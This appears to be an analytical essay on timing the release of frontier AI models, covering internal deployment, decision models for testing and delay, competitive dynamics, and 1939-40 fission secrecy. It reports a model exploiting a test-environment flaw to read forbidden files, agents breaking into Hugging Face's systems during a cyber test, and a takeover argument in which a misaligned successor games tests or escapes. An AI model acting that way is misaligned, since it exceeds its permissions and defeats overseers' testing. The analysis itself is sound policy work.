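# Timing the Release of a Finished Frontier AI Model Known Only to Insiders

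## What happens between the end of training and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence when its developer trains it. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. After training ends, developers spend weeks or sometimes months testing the model, adjusting it, using it internally and debating whether to release it. During that time, the public cannot use the model and may not know it exists.

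The internal–public gap is the difference between the best model a company uses itself and the best it offers outsiders. It seems to be wide in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, though the sources did not quantify the difference. Their claim is also supported by the work of an Anthropic mathematician, who had by then used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

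### The stages of one model's life

Training starts with pretraining, a very large run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grading process scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using this method to teach the company's models to reason at length before they answer. A system card reports a model's capabilities, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards the developer added. It usually appears on release day and can run to 200 pages.

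The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model from particular points in training. Some are special variants, such as "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safeguards. Testers use these because a model that refuses a question about pathogens doesn't reveal what it can do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists testing whether the model could help with biological weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, while some automated biology tests used the final one. Anthropic then assessed risk using both the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints. Some of the evidence behind a release therefore comes from a model slightly different from the one customers get.

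The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Staff use the model for real work at this stage. OpenAI rolled Astra out to its own staff weeks before launch, and its developer and marketing teams used it to cut three hours of camera footage into a promotional video. Internal versions also tend to have more freedom than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a company may let its own model write to experimental code or launch training runs, which it would never allow a customer's chatbot to do. Before staff could use Astra, OpenAI required it to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. Staff use was then restricted for a period, under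 monitoring that alerts a human who can stop the work.

Outside testing overlaps with all of this. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house but gave external evaluators several iterations of the model, and it counts their findings in the launch decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build these models, gives rough figures for how long testing takes in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It says automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Checking whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something worrying. Simulating a whole attack with human participants costs so much that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model. On these figures, capability testing alone would explain a wait of weeks, but not half a year.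 However, the figures exclude building and testing safeguards, which OpenAI gives as the reason for Astra's delay.

The developer then releases the model, often in two steps. A limited release gives access to selected outside organisations, and a general release opens the model to any user or publishes its weights. Limited release can be a stage before general release or a lasting arrangement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. Anthropic runs both kinds of release at once with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users can use Mythos, which has those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude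 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models.

At least on paper, a model moves from one stage to the next according to a safety framework, a policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and commits to safeguards once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, the earliest dating from September 2023. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help with a biological weapon. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

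OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels that affect release timing. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. Companies write and revise these policies themselves, so a framework is better evidence of what a developer intended when writing it than of what the developer will do next.

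### Why "finished" has no single date

Astra shows the difficulty. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It resumed with smaller runs and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, and six days later, on 3 September, it released Astra.

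Astra could be called finished when pretraining ended, when the version that customers received was last changed, when testers got a release candidate, or when staff began to work with it. These dates can be months apart. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI, but kept changing before its release in March 2023. In a hypothetical case, pretraining ends on 1 March, post-training ends on 1 June, staff start using the model on 15 June, and the company releases it on 1 September. The release interval can correctly be given as six months, three months or eleven weeks, depending on the starting date. If two companies count from different starting points, the difference between their intervals reflects how they count more than how cautious they are.

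First internal use looks like a firmer starting point, because that is when the company begins to benefit from a model that others lack, but it is hard to date. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems have no customers who need stable versions, so companies can retrain and reconnect them continuously, without numbered releases to date them by. Developers also seldom publish the date of first internal use. OpenAI says only that Astra's internal rollout came "weeks before launch".

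Outsiders can sometimes set an upper limit on the time between the end of training and release. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1, the point at which its training data ends, and dates the system card 1 September. Training on that data cannot have ended before June, so it ended at most about three months before release.

The end of the interval is also unclear, because testing continues after launch. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on three days in September. It corrected health-test scores distorted by a misconfiguration and added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

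### Who knows, and what they can do about it

The people who train a model are the first to learn what it can do, as its test scores rise from one checkpoint to the next. They can stop the run, change it or restrict access to the weights. The Frontier Model Forum notes that if scores jump, a developer may let only essential teams access the model until safeguards are in place.

Other employees come next, and they mainly gain a tool, which they can use to write software or design the model's successor. Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders should therefore care about internal use even when every released product is safe, because it sets the pace and direction of what comes later. Employees can also object. Mills's account exists because people close to the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI talked to a reporter, some because they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Under the version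 of Anthropic's framework that METR excerpts, though, ordinary staff receive summaries of capability reports with the most sensitive parts removed, while a smaller group sees nearly everything.

Outside testers know less about how the developer built the model but have less stake in its success. One of Anthropic's partners caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and published it. Testers can advise delay, but the developer decides when to release the model.

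Besides advising, officials can prepare defences, warn the operators of power grids or banks, and in some circumstances intervene. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic's earlier Fable and Mythos models were pulled because of government directives.

Selected customers get access to a model before its release. Anthropic says some customers ran their own tests on Claude Fable 5 before it launched. On the day Astra launched, the software company Cognition was building it into its coding agent and already had benchmark results to quote. Early access also gives companies that defend computer networks time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model.

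The public learns last and has the widest range of uses for what it learns, from independent research to crime. The order is not strict. During one internal test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers, who would learn of the model's work without having access to the model.

### Withholding the model, its existence or its abilities

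A company that postpones a model's release can still announce that the model exists and describe what it does. OpenAI did both on 1 September, two days before Astra's release, when it published the model's Critical rating and its perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview in April while restricting who could use it.

Hiding a model's existence is a much stronger step. Rivals don't learn that there is a model to match, but defenders get no warning and regulators don't know to ask questions. It is hard to say how often companies do this, since a well-kept secret leaves no public record. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about internal deployment in general. A model's results can also reveal that it exists. Once Anthropic's mathematician presented the Riemann proof, anyone could infer that a model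 of that strength existed, whether or not the company had described it.

In an intermediate case, people know that a model exists but not what it can do, so they can expect something without knowing which danger to prepare for. This can happen even after release and without any intent to conceal, because the developer may not know what the model can do either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, treats the results of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do.

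### What a company can take back

Most frontier models reach customers through an API, an interface that passes requests over the internet to a model running on computers the developer controls. Because customers never hold the weights, the developer can tighten a filter, slow down a suspicious account or switch the model off for everyone, for example to comply with a directive to suspend it.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them, run them on private machines and train away the refusals. Taking down the original download page doesn't remove the copies. Theft has the same effect, so there is good reason to encrypt checkpoints, as OpenAI did with Astra's, long before a release date is set. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

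A shorter wait is easier to defend when the release can be reversed, because the developer can gather evidence from real use and still step in. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this argument only for risks that build up gradually. The argument is weak for sudden, severe harm, because switching off an API does not delete an attack program that a user has already written with it. News of a model, like released weights, cannot be taken back, because competitors will still know that such a model is possible even if the developer suspends it.

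### Three questions and the evidence on them

A developer with a trained but unreleased model has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and what to test in the meantime. Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Formal models show how the best release date depends on factors such as the speed of rivals, but they need realistic numbers as inputs. Historical cases in which scientists withheld dangerous results or engineers kept software flaws secret have known outcomes, but few of those people used the secret in their daily work, as AI companies do. Dated release records show how long companies have waited, but not whether waiting helped. Documented decisions by companies and the US government in 2026 include reasons, mostly as stated by the parties themselves. Results of pre-release tests are the most direct evidence on what to test, especially where later use exposed something the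 testers had missed. Laws and testimony indicate whom developers must inform and who has found out without being told.

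## Formal models of when to release

The standard formal argument for delay comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers an owner who can preserve land or develop it permanently, when the future benefits of development are uncertain. Waiting lets the owner learn more and still develop later. Economists call this advantage option value, or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible act.

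Suppose a finished model has an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of hiding a serious flaw. Releasing a sound model is worth 10 units, and releasing a flawed one is worth −30. Releasing today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a developer that considered only this average would release. If another month of testing would reveal any flaw, the developer could wait and release only a sound model, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The information from testing is therefore worth 6, and waiting is better if the delay itself loses less than 6 units of value.

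*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general formula for the value of learning before choosing. For a release, it is E[max(release, hold)] − max(E[release], E[hold]), where E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the best average result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a developer that learns more can still make the choice it would have made anyway. This value doesn't depend on the developer disliking risk.

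Fisher compares this with the investment theory of the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. In their example, a firm can build a factory now, at a cost it can never recover, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Building now uses up the option to wait, and the firm should count that loss as part of the factory's cost. The loss can be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports simulations in which a firm does best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Fisher considers the two theories equivalent, but Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) separates the value of learning for someone who waits from the net value of waiting. If the month of testing in the earlier example costs 1, learning is worth 6 but the net value of waiting is only 5.

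Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something and cannot easily reverse a release. If the developer learned nothing from the month of testing, waiting would be worth 2 − 1 = 1, which is less than releasing today. If the developer could withdraw a flawed model fast enough to cut the loss from 30 to 5, releasing today would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, the same as waiting. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason to delay publishing a model's weights than to delay offering the model through an API.

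Some flaws also appear only in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns both by waiting and by scaling up. Their regulator does not know how the firm learns and suspects that the firm underweights harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, revised as evidence comes in. A limited release that widens in steps is closer to this policy than a single launch date. However, the proof assumes that scaling up is irreversible, which is only partly true of a model behind an API.

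### When to stop testing

The example above assumed that one month of testing would settle the matter. In practice, each day without a find makes a flaw a little less likely, and the developer has to decide when to stop. The following stopping rule is an illustration, and no company is known to use it. It needs four numbers:

- q is the chance, at the start, that the model has a serious undiscovered flaw.
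- λ is the daily rate at which testing finds the flaw if it exists.
- L is the loss that the developer avoids by finding it before release.
- c is the cost of one day's delay.

A sound model passes every test, while a flawed one passes t days of testing with probability e^(−λt). If q is the probability of a flaw before testing, the odds of a flaw after t days without finding one are q/(1−q) × e^(−λt). Let p be the current probability of a flaw. Another day of testing finds a flaw with probability λp, and finding it saves L. The developer should keep testing while λpL is greater than c, the cost of another day, and release when it falls to c.

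Suppose the initial chance of a serious flaw is q = 0.2, testing finds an existing flaw at a rate of λ = 0.1 per day, releasing with the flaw causes a loss of L = 1000, and each day of delay costs c = 5. On the first day, testing is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1000 = 20, four times the cost of delay. If testing finds nothing, its daily value falls to the cost of delay when the chance of a flaw reaches 5%, since 0.1 × 0.05 × 1000 = 5. The odds of a flaw have then fallen from 0.25 to about 0.053, a factor of 4.75, which takes ln(4.75)/0.1, or about 16, days. The developer releases at that point, with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, because further testing would cost more than it saves.

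Delay may do harm beyond lost sales and lost benefits to users if staff and automated agents are using the model in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, from "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger one. Pausing training stops step hazard, but state hazard continues as long as the model runs. If this daily risk raises c from 5 to 10, the developer should release when the chance of a flaw reaches 10%, after about 8 days.

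Risky internal use only partly justifies an earlier release. Internal use normally continues after release, so c should include only the part of the risk that release would reduce, for example because outside researchers would notice misbehaviour that staff had missed. The developer can also reduce c by restricting internal use during testing, which in the example would again make the full 16 days of testing worthwhile.

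| Assumptions (q = 0.2 throughout) | Days of testing | Chance of a flaw at release |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1, L = 1000, c = 5 | 16 | 5% |
| λ = 0.1, L = 1000, c = 10 | 8 | 10% |
| λ = 0.1, L = 10,000, c = 5 | 39 | 0.5% |
| λ = 0.01, L = 10,000, c = 5 | 156 | 5% |
| λ = 0.01, L = 1000, c = 5 | 0 | 20% |

The wait depends heavily on the size of the possible loss and the quality of the tests. If the possible loss is ten times larger, the wait grows from 16 days to 39. If the tests are also ten times weaker, it grows to five months. With the original loss and weak tests, the rule gives no wait at all, because a day of testing reduces the expected loss by only 2, less than the 5 lost to delay. Release may still be unsafe in that case, because the rule compares releasing now with releasing later and leaves out never releasing. A developer with poor tests and a 20% chance of a serious flaw might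 do best to build better tests or shelve the model.

Holding λ constant also overstates how well testers detect flaws in later weeks. They probably find the easy flaws first, so a third week without finding a flaw is weaker evidence than a first, and the chance of a flaw falls more slowly than the formula implies.

### Rivals and the head start for defenders

A developer may also hold a model back while others make repairs, such as patching software flaws the model found. The delay is then useful only if the repairs arrive before a rival has a comparable model. Suppose a repair takes 90 days on average and a rival arrives after 210 days on average. If both times are exponentially distributed, so that the daily chance of each event stays the same no matter how much time has passed, the chance that a given repair comes first is (1/90) ÷ (1/90 + 1/210), or 70%.

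So three repairs in ten come too late, even though the average rival arrives four months after the average repair. Halving the average repair time to 45 days would raise the share completed in time to 82%. If the repair time stayed the same but the rival arrived after 90 days on average, the share would fall to 50%. The result also depends on the shape of the distributions. If every repair took exactly 90 days, the rival would arrive first 35% of the time instead of 30%. Researchers have measured how often a second party rediscovers a software flaw, but a developer would have to guess how soon a rival will match an AI model's abilities from how quickly rivals caught up in the past.

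Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a fuller model of the same problem. A lab gives a new AI model to defenders immediately and to attackers after a delay the lab chooses. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. Each week, each side's chance of completing its next step depends on which AI model it has.

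The attackers' shorter path explains the result. At the success rates assumed for Claude Mythos Preview, attackers need about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders need about 10 to ship a patch. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they need nearly 12 weeks, and the average defender ships a patch first. Giving everyone a better model does not help defenders much. As both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos, the frequency of attacks in the simulation rose from 0.27 to 0.34. An embargo on everyone doesn't help either, since both sides still have the old model.

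For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, Landolt and colleagues calculate a best window of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. This figure is fragile. It assumes two flaws, and with only one the best window falls to 12 rounds. GPT-5.1, playing five expert "personas", estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The researchers could not base the cost of delay on public data, so they tried a range of values and picked one in the middle. Their more robust finding is that giving defenders some head start beat simultaneous release in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the pair of models. The simulations leave out rival labs, which the researchers name as future work, although a rival's release would close the window whatever the first lab had planned.

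### When one optimist or one pessimist decides

When several companies have the same capability, any of them can make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if every company wants only the common good. Each company estimates the value of release with some error. If release is harmful, the company that most overestimates its value is the most likely to go ahead, and the more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate it enough to release.

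If each of N holders independently has probability p of wrongly deciding to release a harmful model, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five holders and p = 10%, that chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

The calculation assumes that the holders err independently. AI companies use similar tests, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance would be 10% again. Commercial pressure, however, raises the chance by increasing p for each company.

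The reverse happens when any one party can block a release. Suppose that five bodies must all approve a model that would do more good than harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one refuses, and the group loses the model's benefits, is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the permanent members' veto on the United Nations Security Council. AI may have both problems at once. A company's safety team, its board and a government agency might each be able to stop a release, while any rival with a similar model can release its own without asking them.

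Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The holders could pool what they know, though that is awkward when the information is dangerous. Each could demand stronger evidence before acting, assuming it is the most optimistic of the group. Or they could vote. In the example with five holders, a majority wrongly favours release less than 1% of the time. All of these remedies require the holders to know roughly how many others there are, which is difficult when a company keeps its model secret from them.

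Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this admission. The historical record is hard to interpret because people may remember the successes better than the failures, but it does show that a rule against acting alone has drawbacks too, especially if it also discourages people from exposing wrongdoing.

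### What rivals know about each other

Secrecy also affects how rivals behave before anyone has a finished model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's "enmity", e, measures how much it minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

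With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because both choose full safety. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team cuts precautions to make up for its weakness. It rises to 42% if each team knows both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions, or the rival could overtake it by cutting more.

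Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, teams mind losing less, and taking risks matters more than skill. The risk is then 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if each team knows only its own. It is still lowest, at 50%, if no team knows even its own capability. But a company will almost certainly know how good its own model is, so in practice the choice is between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on the other conditions.

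Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high enough, the leader has a selfish reason to pause and let safety research catch up, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model. The longer the lag before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, so breaking an informal truce becomes more tempting.

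The two models differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners if its only response is to race harder. But if firms are trying to restrain each other, the same knowledge lets each check that the other is keeping to the truce. Fudenberg and Koh's setting more closely resembles frontier companies, which compete through many generations of models. However, in their version with hidden progress, an AI model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, so that version leaves out the dangers of internal use.

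Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what would remove the incentive to race. In his main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. If a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under the common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Releasing a model through an API reveals far less than publishing the research behind it, so his result on openness is of little help in deciding how soon to launch a product.

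### The case against delaying only the public release

In mid-2026, while Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos from the public, the AI Futures Project published an essay, *Beware delaying public deployment*, that opposes this kind of delay. Its main concern is a takeover, either by an AI with goals that no human shares or by a small group using AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company uses a new model internally before the public gets it, and the model helps to build its own successor.
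2. The goals of the AI that does the research determine the goals of the successor. If it is misaligned, or loyal to a few people, the successor will be too.
3. By the time a successor is capable of taking over, it is probably too late to block its public release. It might behave well in tests in order to pass them, outmanoeuvre its opponents politically, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful.
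4. Safety efforts should therefore concentrate on development and internal deployment, which a delay in public release does not slow.
5. Delay also widens the internal–public gap. Society has less chance to understand and respond to the technology, power becomes more concentrated, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models.
6. Companies should therefore not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

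The gap between insiders and the public is roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the speed of internal progress. If AI assistance doubles that speed, a three-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a six-month delay did before. A short delay, such as the 8 or 16 days in the stopping rule, would add little to the gap and so do limited damage, while an open-ended delay could add a lot.

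The argument depends much more on the claim that goals pass from one model to the next, which has less support. The essay illustrates this claim with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one misaligned system builds another. A scenario can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is. Researchers can test and retrain a successor no matter which system helped build it, though this becomes harder as AI does more of the research. If people can reliably catch inherited goals, testing before public release is more useful than the essay suggests.

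The argument is weakest on misuse by humans. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, but calls the effect over roughly one to five years unclear. In the longer run, it expects delay to do harm because society would be less prepared if the public later received a much stronger model all at once. It also considers the risk of catastrophic misuse of Mythos-level models quite low.

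Landolt and colleagues' model supports a middle course of giving defenders the AI model before the public. According to the essay, such a limited release forgoes most of the benefits of a public one. They can both be right because they concern different benefits. Software maintainers can fix flaws before the public has the model, but releasing it to a few dozen selected partners does not give voters and officials a sense of what AI can do. Biology may need a different approach. The essay suggests that attackers have a greater advantage there than in cybersecurity, but that it is easier to build in refusals without hindering defenders.

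The essay considers copying by rivals plausibly the biggest drawback of early release. Competitors can use a public model to speed up their research, or train their own models on its outputs (distillation). This brings forward dangerous capabilities and shortens the leader's head start. In the earlier example, if copying cut the average time a rival takes to match the leader's next model from 210 days to 110, the share of repairs completed in time would fall from 70% to 55%. The essay judges that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, but estimates neither. Blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research might help, if rivals cannot get around the blocks.

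Delaying release may also be a first step towards slowing development. The essay calls this very possible and asks people who favour delay for this reason to say so. A company that has learned to hold back a product may find it easier to hold back an internal system, and a government that can stop a release may later acquire powers over training. But delay could also speed development up. In Gan's models, customers, capability research and safety research all compete for the same chips, so a company that isn't serving a new model to the public could use the spare chips to train the next one. His results on racing also suggest that if only one company delays, its rivals would slow down only partly.

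The essay is therefore more convincing as an argument for restricting internal use than for releasing models early. Its strongest restriction appears in a footnote, which proposes that models close to automating AI research should go to the public before their developer uses them for that research. This would close the gap by delaying internal use rather than speeding up release, but it would remove a period in which the developer might discover problems. To address this, the essay suggests trying such models first in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

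### The numbers nobody has measured

None of these models can produce a release date, because nobody has measured the quantities that matter most. The largest unknown in the stopping rule is λ, the rate at which testing finds serious flaws. Measuring it would require knowing what the testers missed. A developer could plant flaws in a model and count how many the testers catch, but the result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones. The initial chance of a flaw and the size of the loss are also judgments. No one has quantified the daily risk of internal deployment or how much of it a public release would remove.

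For competition between companies, the missing numbers are how long rivals need to catch up, how much a public release speeds them up, and how strongly they respond when one company holds back. The most important missing number for the AI Futures argument is how often a model's goals carry over to a successor it helps build.

Gan's model adds the productivity of safety research, meaning how much a month of it reduces the chance of catastrophe. A regulator in the model promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year. On Gan's main assumptions, no policy can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as he supposes. He derived his productivity value from the AI Futures Project's guesses about how much a safety regime would reduce the risk, not from measurements.

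## Scientists who withheld dangerous results

Scientists have had to decide several times whether to publish dangerous work, and they left good records of how they decided, though no past case supplies the numbers missing from these models. Nuclear physicists kept findings secret during the Second World War. Molecular biologists postponed certain experiments in 1974 without hiding anything they knew. In 2012, influenza researchers held back two papers for a few months and stopped experiments for a year.

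### Nuclear fission: the failed agreement of 1939

Late in 1938, scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, it could start a chain reaction that might power a city or destroy one. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a reaction since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that leading British physicists thought his reaction unworkable, which it was at the time, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

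When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his proposal to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was most likely to get the same results. Szilard warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he asked for no commitment and promised only to send a cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, describing his own work on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

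Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing and sent their papers to *Physical Review*. Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When Fermi learned of the French paper, he thought there was no longer any reason for secrecy. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

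On 31 March Szilard's group cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support.

Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium in February. Szilard wrote back at once that the report concerned only a few delayed neutrons, which he considered harmless, but Joliot still answered that he would publish. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*. Weart, using papers from both sides, found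 several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and expected others to publish first. His team needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of German and Soviet hands, and as far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan.

In a letter of 19 April, Joliot agreed in principle but wrote that an agreement had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. Taken literally, that included the German laboratories Szilard wanted to keep uninformed.

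The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits it with setting off official uranium research in Britain and Germany. Delaying publication might have gained some months, though probably not many. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a *New York Times* headline of 30 April 1939 about uranium wrecking New York. The headline followed an open meeting of physicists whose speakers included Niels Bohr.

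### Nuclear fission: the secrecy that held

The outbreak of war in September 1939 led scientists in France, Britain and Germany to stop publishing on fission, which Szilard's cables had failed to achieve. American and Soviet scientists largely kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations. The US government declined to act, and at an April 1940 meeting of its uranium committee, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

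Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised the censorship that spring and summer through the National Research Council. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them to a subcommittee of six, and he told the editors which ones to hold. Authors would eventually get credit from the original date. In the American Institute of Physics' *Gregory Breit* (1975), an interview by Weart, Breit recalled naming the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He consulted people he trusted, without official clearance, and left Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him. Smyth judged the arrangement very successful and stressed that it was voluntary. It was still nominally in force in June 1945.

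The censorship had gaps at first. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published a paper in *Physical Review* on making neptunium, without seeing that this was the first step towards the bomb material plutonium. Weeks earlier, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting the whole route. The British-based physicist Rudolf Peierls had also published a method for calculating how much uranium a bomb would need. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian says two Soviet physicists used it to calculate a figure of 10 kilograms.

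The most consequential secret may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group's work, decided to keep the result secret. German physicists then made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

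Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure could "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army officials learned that impurities could explain the bad result, but considered pure enough graphite too expensive. Holloway mentions other reasons for the German failure. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, was unclear about how much material a bomb needed, and in 1942 he asked the armaments minister for only a very small sum. The German researchers were also divided among themselves. Withholding the measurement probably made a German reactor harder to build, but there is no good way to show that it prevented a German bomb.

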